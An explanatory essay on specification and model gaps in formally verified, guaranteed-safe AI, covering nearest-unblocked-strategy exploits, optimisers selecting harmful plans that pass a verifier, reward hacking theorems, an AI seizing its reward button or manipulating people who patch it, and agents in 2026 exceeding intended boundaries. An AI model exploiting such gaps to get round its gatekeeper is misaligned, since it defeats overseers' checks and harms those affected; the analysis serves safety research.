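# Specification gaps in formally verified and guaranteed-safe AI

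## What a formal safety guarantee claims, and the worry about unblocked strategies

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, usually software or hardware, meets a precisely written requirement. In 2023 and 2024, several AI researchers proposed extending it to very capable AI systems, an approach called guaranteed-safe AI. An AI's plan or program would take effect only after a checker had confirmed a proof that it meets a formal safety requirement. A valid proof rules out whatever the requirement forbids. It is less clear whether the proof protects against harmful options that the requirement fails to mention, which a capable system may well find when searching for ways to reach its goal.

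### The nearest unblocked strategy

The worry predates the proposals. Its standard statement is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a wiki that covers AI alignment. Suppose an AI's decision criterion ranks option X highest. The programmers dislike X and add a penalty that they think covers everything like it. The AI may then choose X′, the option most similar to X that the penalty misses.

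The article's main example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it finds the option of giving people heroin, which the programmers penalize heavily. The AI then turns to cocaine, researching a drug that is on nobody's list, building a separate machine that administers heroin, paying humans to do it, and finally an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. The programmers widen the penalty each time. After the last patch, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and seems to behave well, until it has become too capable for anyone to edit against its will and finds that it could make human brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

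Each patch in this story works when the programmers apply it. The problem returns only when the AI becomes more capable and gains new options, so good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch covers options the AI might gain later.

Arbital lists conditions under which to expect this pattern. The AI must be searching, so that blocking one option leads it to another that serves the same end. The domain must be too rich for anyone to be sure of having described all the neighbours of X. The people in charge must lack an exact test for what they value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the whole board and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess is too big for that, but it fails the third condition, because a program can recognise a won game without error, so nobody has to keep patching its definition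 of good play.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the article that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises something minus an ad hoc penalty, because such a design "looks totally doomed". He reads the problem as an argument against AIs with explicit, directly defined goals rather than a difficulty that every AI will face. Guaranteed-safe AI often keeps the general structure that Christiano dismisses, in which a system pursues a task subject to a written restriction, but replaces the penalty with a proof.

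### Three components and a definition

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, gives the fullest account of the approach. It describes three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs could affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement, in the world model's terms, of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability of a violation.

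The AI proposes either a single output or a whole policy, which is a rule that turns what the AI has observed so far into its next action. The world model gives the range of possible outcomes, and the specification defines which of them are acceptable. The proposal is put into use only after the verifier establishes that the range contains no unacceptable outcomes, or that their probability is low enough. Nobody needs to trust or even understand the AI, which can be an opaque neural network as long as its proposal passes.

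The world model is included because most harms happen outside the computer. It lets a verifier check relations between the AI's inputs and outcomes in the world, such as whether an action leads to somebody's injury. Without it, the verifier can only check relations between the AI's inputs and outputs, for instance that a small change to an image does not change the label.

Definition 3.1 in the paper sets three criteria for a guaranteed-safe system:

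- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or a weaker assurance that an estimate converges on the right answer as computation increases.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overestimates what could happen instead of underestimating it.

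An appendix defines a world model as a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. The framework uses a set instead of a single distribution to represent Knightian uncertainty, the kind to which nobody can assign one probability. A specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. None of these functions takes the real world as an input. Only the requirement that the model cover all relevant effects connects the mathematics to the place where the AI will operate, and a proof checker cannot check whether the model meets that requirement.

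Two other proposals take a similar approach. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) would extend the requirement to hardware, so that graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesisers would operate only with a machine-checkable proof of compliance. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system into use only with a checked proof that its risk of unsafe behaviour stays under a fixed limit.

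### What a proof about a water tank covers

A guarantee of this kind is a conditional statement. If the world behaves as model M allows, then policy π satisfies specification φ with probability at least 1 − δ. In symbols, let M(π) be the set of probability distributions over future histories that M allows when π is running. The verifier has to show that

P(φ) ≥ 1 − δ for every P in M(π).

When δ is zero, the claim is that no violation can occur in M.

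In a toy example, a controller must keep the water in a tank below 50°C. It has a heater, a thermometer and a valve that lets in cold water and pushes warm water out through an overflow pipe. The model M makes four assumptions: the heater warms the water by at most 2°C a minute, the water does not get warmer while the heater is off, opening the valve never warms the water, and the thermometer is accurate to within 1°C. The specification φ requires the water to be below 50°C at every moment. The policy π reads the thermometer once a minute and runs the heater for the next minute only if the reading is below 46°C. It may open or close the valve at any time.

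To prove this, suppose the water is below 50°C at the start of some minute. If the heater comes on, the reading was below 46°C, so the true temperature was below 47°C and stays below 49°C for the whole minute. If the heater stays off, the temperature does not rise, so it remains below 50°C. In both cases the water is still below 50°C when the next minute starts, and the same argument applies. A tank that starts below 50°C therefore never reaches it.

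The guarantee covers every sequence of readings, every pattern of thermometer error up to a degree and every use of the valve, as long as the assumptions hold. No finite series of tests could establish as much. M can also be crude. The real heater may add 1.3°C in one minute and 1.8°C in another, and M does not have to predict which. It is a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, also uses a temperature below 50 to illustrate that a claim can be accurate without being exact.

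But the proof does not cover where the overflow pipe leads. If the pipe empties into a stream, a controller can flush warm water into the stream all day and still satisfy φ. The proof also does not cover a thermometer that comes loose and hangs in the cool air of the room. The reading then stays low, the heater stays on, and the water passes 50°C while the proof remains valid.

### Specification gap and model gap

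The stream is an example of a specification gap, a harm that the formal specification permits. The loose thermometer is an example of a model gap, something that can happen in the real world but that the world model rules out or does not represent. One way to tell them apart is to imagine perfecting either the model or the specification. A model that tracked the stream and every fish in it would not stop the flushing, because φ would still allow it. The thermometer problem would remain even if the specification covered everything people care about, because the verifier would still use a model in which the thermometer never comes loose.

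The gaps are linked, though, because an omission from the specification permits the same omission from the model. Definition 3.1 requires a model of all effects *relevant to the safety specification*, so if φ doesn't mention the stream, a model without a stream meets the definition. Improving the model's account of the tank will not reveal the missing stream.

A single formula can have both gaps. A sample specification in Dalrymple's thesis requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. The formula computes this probability from a predicate called "Harmed" and a function called "WorldModel". If "Harmed" means bodily injury, a plan that empties people's bank accounts passes. If "WorldModel" leaves out a way the controller can injure people, a plan that uses it also passes, even if the definition of harm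 is adequate.

Critics have objected most strongly to the model gap. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets, and that even with such rules, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about initial conditions. Any proof would then be about a simplified representation, not the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that the model only has to be sound, which is a weaker requirement than completeness. That seems right, since the tank proof needed an upper limit on the heater but no theory of turbulence. However, the proof also needed the limit on thermometer error to be true, and engineers learn that sort of fact from experience with thermometers, not from proof.

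Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a way to discount a guarantee for model error. If the probability that M is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe over n steps deserves at least (1 − ε)ⁿ confidence in the real world. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is ten thousand, this lower bound is about 37%, even though the proof is certain relative to M. The bound applies only if ε still holds when a capable AI chooses the steps, and the AI's choices may favour situations in which M is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give no similar formula for errors in φ, but they suggest checking against several specifications or a distribution over them.

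### Proofs and patches

A proof over all modelled cases clearly differs in kind from a list of patches in one respect. The programmers in the happiness story learned of each bad option by watching the AI approach it, whereas a verifier has to cover every option in M, including those nobody has thought of. This extends the tic-tac-toe condition to a much larger domain. Within M, no close variant of a forbidden outcome can occur unless φ allows it. This is the sense in which Tegmark and Omohundro say that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. They also argue the converse, that where a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

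An outcome specification also covers some of the cases that the patches covered one by one. An AI can get around a ban on administering heroin by slightly changing its method. If the specification instead requires that nobody become addicted as a result of the AI's actions, a proof would have to rule out the hired humans and the advertising campaign as well as the injection, provided that M can trace how advertisements affect people.

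Yet the method does not dictate what φ contains, so a specification may itself be a list of patches. If it forbids heroin and cocaine by name, a plan to develop a new drug can be proved to satisfy it. The argument that unproved properties can be violated does not help here, because it applies only to properties that somebody has written down. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) asks for harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics, but those laws do not determine which arrangements of matter count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but diverge from it once an AI optimises against the stand-in. A specification may therefore have to be highly accurate when the AI is good at planning.

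Arbital concludes that AIs should work within a set of approved strategies instead of being allowed to do anything that isn't on a blacklist. Guaranteed-safe AI follows this only in part. The verifier rejects any output that lacks a proof, but the proof only has to show that the output avoids the harms in φ, so any consequence that φ does not cover is allowed by default. The admissible set, meaning all the policies or outputs that pass the verifier, can therefore be much larger than the set anyone would approve on inspection. In the tank case, it includes both the controller that never opens the valve and the one that never closes it.

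As proof search and verification require fewer resources, trust in a guarantee depends more on the inputs to the proof. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of ARIA's thesis, that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". How reliable these are will vary with the task. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials, which they think is quite easy to specify. It is close to the chess case, where a program can recognise a won game, although a thief with a stolen password would also have valid credentials. "Do not harm anyone" is much closer to the happiness example.

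## How an optimiser selects what the specification leaves out

A verifier determines which plans may run, and an optimiser then chooses among the plans that pass, normally picking the one that does the task best. The danger from a gap in the specification therefore depends both on how many harmful plans pass and on whether those plans tend to do the task well.

### One harmful plan in a thousand

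Let A be the admissible set, V(x) the task value of a plan x, and H the set of plans that would cause harm in the real world. The plans in both A and H are the ones that get through a specification gap or a model gap. The risk they pose depends on how the proposer chooses:

| Proposer | Chooses | Causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any plan in A, with equal chances | with probability \|A ∩ H\| / \|A\| |
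| Optimising | the plan in A with the highest V | if the best harmful plan in A scores above the best harmless one |
| Hostile | a harmful plan, if it can find one | if A contains any harmful plan it can find |

Suppose a company asks an AI system for the cheapest way to move a chemical by road. The specification limits speed, load and drivers' hours. Nobody thought to include checking the tanker's pressure valve, because every haulier does that anyway. A thousand plans pass the verifier, and 999 of them include the check. The cheapest of those 999 costs £20,000. The remaining plan is the same as that one except that it omits the check, and it costs £19,800.

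A random choice picks the dangerous plan with probability 0.1%, but an optimiser picks it every time because it costs the least. A saving of £1 would have had the same effect as a saving of £200. The size of the possible accident makes no difference, because V measures only cost.

The example assumes that the cheapest plan is cheapest because it skips the safeguard. If harm were unrelated to cost, the cheapest plan would be harmful with probability 0.1%, the same as a plan chosen at random. If the safeguard saved more in insurance premiums than it cost, the optimiser would never choose the plan without it, though a hostile proposer still would.

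As a rough model of the cases in between, suppose each plan's task value is an independent draw from a bell curve, and the one harmful plan gets a bonus for skipping the safeguard. With a bonus of one standard deviation, the harmful plan is the best about 1.6% of the time. This rises to about 12% with two standard deviations and about 41% with three. A wider search makes a harmful result more likely, even if the share of harmful plans stays the same. If a million plans pass, still with one in a thousand harmful, and each harmful plan has the two-deviation bonus, the best plan is harmful about 82% of the time. This happens because a fixed bonus matters more at the far end of the curve, where the best plans from a wide search lie.

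How strongly harm is related to task value varies by task. Safeguards usually take money or time, which is a general reason to expect a positive relation when the harm comes from omitting them. This reason does not apply to harms that save no one anything.

If the company adds the valve check to its list, the optimiser moves to the next cheapest plan, which may leave out some other unlisted precaution. The company can stop repairing the specification once no harmful plan in A scores higher than the best harmless one. Harmful plans that score lower can stay in A because an optimiser will never choose them, so a specification can be adequate against an optimiser without being perfect. Against a hostile proposer, it has to exclude every harmful plan that the proposer could find.

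### Goodhart's law and omitted attributes

The general form of this problem is Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) formalises the law for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect a numerical reward. The paper defines reward hacking using a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward as long as the system follows that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

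Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* when leaving something out of an objective is harmful. In their model the state of the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. The proof is an exchange argument. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

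One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total utility is 20, with 5 units of each. If the system then maximises only revenue and engagement, it ends with about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, and total utility falls to about 14.1.

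A loss of that size might be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit:

- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach this level form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever optimisation method the robot uses. The first condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it takes, and some technical assumptions about how the attributes combine are met.

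The theorem concerns objectives, but the exchange argument also applies to safety specifications, which are restrictions. Suppose the specification sets a floor under each attribute it lists. The optimiser lowers listed attributes to their floors unless the task gives it a reason to keep them higher, and it lowers unlisted attributes to their physical minimum. The floors limit the damage but do not rule out the bad result, because the second theorem requires only one omitted attribute with a low enough minimum.

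Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain in utility. They acknowledge that this is hard to require when the unmentioned attributes are many and unknown. They also consider letting people revise the objective at regular intervals, which can guarantee improvement if the robot moves slowly enough between revisions and never wastes resources. If the robot may waste resources, a case that resembles the hostile proposer, people can guarantee nothing better than the zero gain they get by switching it off immediately.

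### Hackable rewards and the admissible set

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a related result that does not depend on resources. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable on a set of policies if they rank at least one pair of those policies in opposite order. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but asks only for a clean attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom, there is no such reversal, even though the request still omits the kitchen. An incomplete proxy can therefore be harmless, but only if what it omits matters little enough.

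Their main theorem is that such harmless proxies are rare. Suppose a set of policies has volume, meaning that it contains some policy and every slight variation on it, including small changes in the probability of each action. Then two rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank its policies in the same order or one of them gives all the policies the same score. Considering only near-optimal policies does not help, because they have volume too.

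Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by limiting optimisation, unless they give up on optimising rewards. The gatekeeper in guaranteed-safe AI appears to do the first, but the theorem can still apply within the set of policies it admits. Suppose the gatekeeper accepts any policy whose probability of a violation over a fixed number of steps is below one in ten thousand. If one policy is comfortably below that limit, slight variations on it will also pass, so the admissible set has volume. Some verified policy will then earn more task reward than another that people prefer, unless the task reward and people's preferences give the same ranking throughout the set or one of them ranks every policy in it equally.

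This result is limited because the reversed pair may involve only a trivial difference, or policies that no search would find. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and note that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who hand-built proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. The theorem also covers only finite environments with rewards that depend on the current state and action. A second theorem shows that, for finite sets of policies, a non-trivial proxy without reversals always exists, but it does not ensure that a designer will choose one.

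The other remedy is to limit optimisation. One method that Skalse and colleagues list is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of its options instead of taking the single best one. In the haulage example, a quantilizer that picks from the cheapest 100 of the 1,000 verified plans has a 1% chance of skipping the valve check. That is ten times the risk of a random choice from all 1,000 and a hundredth of the optimiser's, but its plans cost somewhat more on average than the optimiser's. A proof of safety does not require a system to choose this way.

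### Learning from patches

The results so far treat the specification or objective as fixed. People who discover a gap could instead let the system work out what they meant. In the post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. After its owner forbids breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and later a red one. Armstrong suggests that the robot should treat the growing list of bans as examples and infer the general rule that it should not break vases.

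Armstrong's harder example starts from a mixed list of bans: don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, don't obey people when they are drunk. He asks whether a system could infer from these that it should not imprison small children, but leaves the question open. He also worries that the system might learn to manipulate the people who issue the bans.

Two comments on the post suggest when this kind of learning should work. One says that neural networks trained in the usual way tend to find simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be that reward comes from button presses, and a system that learns this rule has a reason to seize the button.

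*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a repaired reward function is not hackable. It uses a definition close to that of *Correlated Proxies*, under which a proxy is hackable if the best policy for it does worse, by the true reward, than a reference policy. This gives repair a definite but modest benchmark, because a policy can match the reference and still fall well short of what people want.

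In guaranteed-safe AI, a learned rule would become part of the specification, and the proof would hold for the rule as learned. If the system has learned a rule that covers all vases, the proof applies to vases of every colour, including ones nobody has made yet. But if the learned rule is slightly narrower than the intended one, the proof covers only the narrower rule, and the optimiser can choose from the cases where the two differ. Learning may well shrink this gap much faster than patching by hand, but a test on randomly chosen cases would not show whether it has removed the cases that would raise the optimiser's score.

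### Bounded specifications and bounded tasks

Proponents respond to the worry about Goodhart's law by arguing that a safety specification is a condition to satisfy, not a quantity to maximise. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications that contain an unbounded score, such as total human happiness. They explain in a footnote that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". For example, a water tank at 40°C already meets a maximum of 50°C, so cooling it further does not improve compliance.

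Bounding an objective doesn't by itself remove the incentive to keep optimising. The probability that nobody comes to harm can't exceed 1, but a system told to maximise it can always gain by raising it from 0.9999 to 0.99999, perhaps by keeping everyone indoors. A threshold removes that incentive. Dalrymple's earlier Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, which *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* sets out, is more demanding. It proposes that there is a set of safety features, each with a maximum value of 0, such that humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe if all of them are near 0, and that available technology can, with high probability, bring them all to 0.

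The deontic feasibility hypothesis is a conjecture with a deliberately narrow scope. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* explains that a specification built on the boundaries between people and their surroundings would cover deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. The post also expresses doubt that any finite set of duties would be enough for existential safety. By the selection argument, a finite set could still be adequate against an optimiser if the harms it omits never help with the task, but probably no one could establish this for an open-ended task.

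Bounded satisfaction prevents an optimiser from driving a flawed measure of safety to an extreme, but it does not help with the tanker. All 1,000 plans satisfy the specification completely, so the specification does not favour any of them. The instruction to minimise cost determines the choice, and that instruction has no threshold.

The instruction could instead be bounded. *Safety first* quotes Dalrymple's plan to specify the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps "a handful of bounded constructive tasks like supplying clean water". In the haulage case, the company could ask for delivery by Friday at under £25,000. If all 1,000 plans meet that request, they count as equally good, and if the system picks one at random, the risk is back to 0.1%. This is much better, and it doesn't require improving the specification. But the chance of choosing the plan without the valve check rises again if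 the system breaks ties by cost, or if its search generates the cheapest plans first and stops at one that qualifies. Customers paying for cheaper or faster results will often want the system to work this way.

### A constraint on a system that still has a task

Proponents can also point out that safety in this framework is a constraint, not one term in a sum. Suppose the company had set a penalty of £10,000 for any plan likely to cause a spill. A plan that risks a spill but saves £15,000 would still show a net gain of £5,000. If the specification instead forbids plans with more than a given probability of a spill, and the model predicts spills correctly, the gatekeeper will reject any plan above that limit, however much it saves. Christiano's complaint about ad hoc penalties therefore has much less force here.

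A constraint does not make the system pursue the purpose behind it, though. When a constraint reduces task performance, the best plan it allows usually lies at its limit. If the company tolerates a violation probability of 10⁻⁴ for each plan and riskier plans save money, the optimiser will tend to choose plans with a probability close to 10⁻⁴. Ten thousand such plans would then produce about one violation, even though every plan complied with the limit. People who set the limit should therefore expect the actual risk to be close to it.

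The more value an optimiser loses by acting safely, the more it can gain from a gap in the specification. Let V₀ be the value of the best plan without any specification and V₁ the value of the best plan that is actually safe. A plan that exploits a gap can gain at most V₀ − V₁ over the best safe plan, so an optimiser has nothing to gain from a gap if the two values are equal. Loose wording is therefore less risky in a rule that barely reduces the value of the best plan than in one that blocks the most valuable way to do the task.

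A proof's coverage of every modelled case matters most when an optimiser chooses the plan. Even if 99.9% of plans are safe, the optimiser may select an unsafe one, as the tanker example shows. Within the model and the specification, a sound proof about every plan that passes applies to whichever plan the optimiser picks, however wide the search.

This advantage is weaker when the guarantee is only an estimate that converges on a correct bound as computation increases. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that such an estimate may be wrong at any given point, because the calculation can miss some possible outcomes. An optimiser makes such errors more serious because, among plans that look safe, it will favour those that save money by taking risks the verifier has underestimated. A similar problem arises when a planner exploits errors in a learned world model.

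However, no form of proof covers a harm that is missing from both the model and the specification. In 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly went outside the boundaries their developers intended. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that formal verification protected those boundaries, so the incidents illustrate the pressure agents can put on restrictions, not the failure of a proof.

The pressure on an optimiser to select a harm that the specification omits is likely to be greatest when causing that harm is the means of doing the task well. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write a specification that stops AI systems from exploiting human psychology, or build a sound overapproximation of human psychology to check it against. This may hardly matter for a system that plans railway timetables, but a sales plan improves when it exploits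 people's weaknesses more effectively, so a system searching for the best sales plan will tend to find ways to do so.

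## Writing the safety specification

An optimiser can choose any plan the specification permits, so safety depends heavily on how the specification is written. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of writing one from S0 to S7, according to how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. S0 means having no specification. At S1, human judges rate the system by intuition, and at S2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. S7 is an ideal specification that encodes everything people might want in every context. Levels S3 to S6 use more formal specifications, and each leaves a different gap. The table compares these four levels for a robot that carries medicines around a hospital.

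| Specification | What people supply | What the verifier checks | A harmful plan that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written narrow property (S3) | A formula about measured quantities such as distance and speed | Every modelled trip satisfies the formula | The robot never touches anyone but blocks a fire exit |
| Formula with a learned predicate (S4) | A formula, plus a neural network trained to recognise a concept such as distress | The formula holds if the network's output is taken as correct | The robot passes a patient whose distress the network misses |
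| AI-drafted parts (S5) | Human approval of every part | The combined formula holds | The robot uses a permission that arises only when two approved parts combine |
| Comprehensive definition of harm (S6) | A definition of harm, with values for outcomes and a baseline | Harm stays within the permitted limit | The robot causes a loss that the baseline treats as normal |

### Narrow formulas and learned concepts

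Engineers routinely write narrow properties for robots, drones and medical devices. They often use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A property for the hospital robot might be

G₍₀,₆₀₀₎ (d < 0.5 → v = 0)

G means "at every moment", and its subscript limits the claim to the first 600 seconds of a trip. The variable d is the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person, v is the robot's speed, and the arrow means "if … then". During that time, the robot must stand still whenever somebody is within half a metre.

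A simpler rule would require the robot to stay at least half a metre from everyone, but no robot can guarantee that, because people walk up to robots. The weaker rule is provable if the world model limits how fast people approach. But it also requires the robot to stay still when a crowd is trying to get past it to a fire exit. Weakening a rule to make it provable can create this kind of gap.

When some risk is unavoidable, the specification can limit a probability instead. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a component with at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C during its operation. In probabilistic computation tree logic, a notation for such claims, this is roughly

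P≤0.01 [ F₍₀,T₎ (c > 15) ]

P≤0.01 means that the event in square brackets has a probability of at most 0.01. F means "at some moment", which here is between the start of the operation and its end at time T. The variable c is the component's temperature in degrees Celsius. The formula treats 15.1°C and 150°C alike, so a controller with a 1% chance of melting the component passes. Engineers can add a stricter limit for higher temperatures only if they anticipate the need for one.

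Narrow properties can cover more when engineers write them for a whole system instead of a single component. Nobody has a formal definition of correct object recognition for a self-driving car's camera, but a rule against collisions is much easier to state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving such cars a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others, so that a car could cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist.

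Some concepts are too hard to define by measured quantities, so a formula can instead use a neural network as a predicate, a function that returns true or false for a situation. Suppose the hospital robot must call a nurse whenever it meets a patient in distress, and a network trained on labelled camera images classifies patients as distressed or not. The verifier can prove that the robot calls a nurse whenever the network returns true, but not that the network recognises distress correctly. If each call delays the delivery, an optimiser will favour routes and camera angles that make the network return true less often.

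More training data may not solve the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data cannot identify a person's preferences uniquely, even in unlimited amounts. If a nurse always sends the robot down the east corridor, the reason could be that patients are asleep in the west corridor or that its floor is slippery. More records of the same choice will not show which reason is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider requiring an AI never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this would need a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult with black-box models.

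Having people audit every part of an AI-drafted specification avoids relying on an opaque predicate, but the guarantee then depends on how well the auditors read formulas. They also have to check how the parts combine. For example, one approved part might let a hospital robot enter any room with an open door, while another lets it open doors along its route. Together, these parts would let it open the door to an isolation ward and enter, which the auditors may not have intended.

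### Reach-avoid specifications

A conservative specification requires something sufficient for safety, even if this also excludes some safe behaviour. Ammann, who wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests defining which states of the world are acceptable in a particular context, and defining the task separately. The result is a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a goal without entering any of a set of listed states. For the hospital robot, this could be

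F₍₀,₆₀₀₎ R ∧ G₍₀,₆₀₀₎ ¬A

R means the robot is at the right ward with the medicines, and A means the world is in one of the listed bad states. The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". The robot must arrive within ten minutes, and no listed state may occur during that time.

Listing forbidden states instead of forbidden actions covers every way of reaching those states. If A includes every state with a blocked fire exit, a proof rules out the robot blocking the exit with its own body or with a trolley it has pushed, provided the model represents both. The goal is also bounded, like the haulage request for delivery by Friday, because arriving after five minutes satisfies it no better than arriving after nine.

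But A still lists only the bad states that somebody thought of. The designers could instead list the acceptable states and require the robot to stay within them. The two formulas are equivalent if the acceptable states are exactly those outside A. In practice, a list of acceptable states also excludes states that nobody considered, which a list of bad states allows. Both lists can only use the variables in the model, so if the model has no variable for noise, neither will stop the robot from waking patients at night.

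### Allowlists

Omohundro's example of a DNA synthesiser applies the same reversal to outputs. A biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the machine must provably make nothing else. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a conservative limit. That would need a world model linking molecular structure to disease. Omohundro's design leaves the biological judgement to the board, so the machine only has to compare each order with the list.

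A blocklist of dangerous DNA sequences would have the unblocked-strategy problem. DNA has four letters, so a harmful sequence of 100 letters has 300 variants that differ by one letter and 44,550 that differ by two. Some of these may have much the same effect, and a blocklist containing only the original sequence would miss them all. An allowlist excludes every variant that the board has not approved.

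With a blocklist, the board has to anticipate every harmful sequence, because the machine will make any the board misses. An allowlist only requires the board to be right about the sequences it approves. If the board forgets a harmless one, a customer has to wait, but the sequence itself doesn't hurt anyone.

But the machine also refuses almost every harmless sequence. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 100 letters, so the board can only ever review a tiny fraction. The machine would refuse a newly designed vaccine component until the board approved it, although designing new molecules is a main reason to use AI in biology. Customers will probably press the board to approve whole families of sequences to save time. The board would then have to predict the effects of sequences it has not examined, which the allowlist was meant to avoid.

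The allowlist also leaves a gap if the board reviews sequences only one at a time. Someone could order approved fragments and join them elsewhere into something the board would have refused. The board can close this gap by reviewing combinations too, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the list.

Ammann proposes a test that falls between a list and a full prediction of harm. It would reject a virus if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, according to a model of how those proteins interact with the proteins on the cell's surface. The test wouldn't require a list of dangerous viruses, but Ammann acknowledges that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. It is narrower in scope than the allowlist because it covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a toxin could pass.

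### Harm relative to doing nothing

ARIA's 2026 thesis gives a third conservative design, a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, as in the sample specification from the 2024 thesis. With that specification's limit of 10⁻⁴, one way to write it is

P(H_π ∧ ¬H₀) ≤ 10⁻⁴

H_π means that a person comes to harm when the system follows policy π. H₀ means that the same person would have come to harm if the system had done nothing.

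Counting only people who would otherwise have been unharmed can be much stricter than comparing totals. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients will die without treatment. An AI's treatment plan would save 90 of them but kill 20 others, so deaths would fall from 100 to 30. A specification that compared totals would accept the plan, but the do-nothing specification would reject it because 20 deaths in 10,000 is 0.2%, twenty times the limit.

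The number of people harmed in this sense is also hard to measure. A clinical trial could show that 1% of untreated patients die and 0.3% of treated patients do. If 10,000 patients are treated, those figures are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 30 of them dying because of the treatment, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. The world model has to supply the missing information, and the guarantee depends on whether that information is correct.

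The choice of baseline leaves further gaps. If the baseline is inaction, a robot that sees a patient collapse and does nothing meets the specification, because it has made no difference. This baseline is also too lenient when inaction would be disastrous. Suppose a city would lose all its electricity without an AI controller. A plan that cuts off a hospital to save money would then meet the specification, because the hospital would have lost power anyway. The designers could instead use the previous controller's behaviour as the baseline, but they would then accept whatever harm that controller normally caused.

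### A formal definition of harm

Philosophers have found similar problems with defining harm as being worse off than one would otherwise have been. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. One camp holds refugees, and another close by holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, but it still seems right to say that the drone harmed them.

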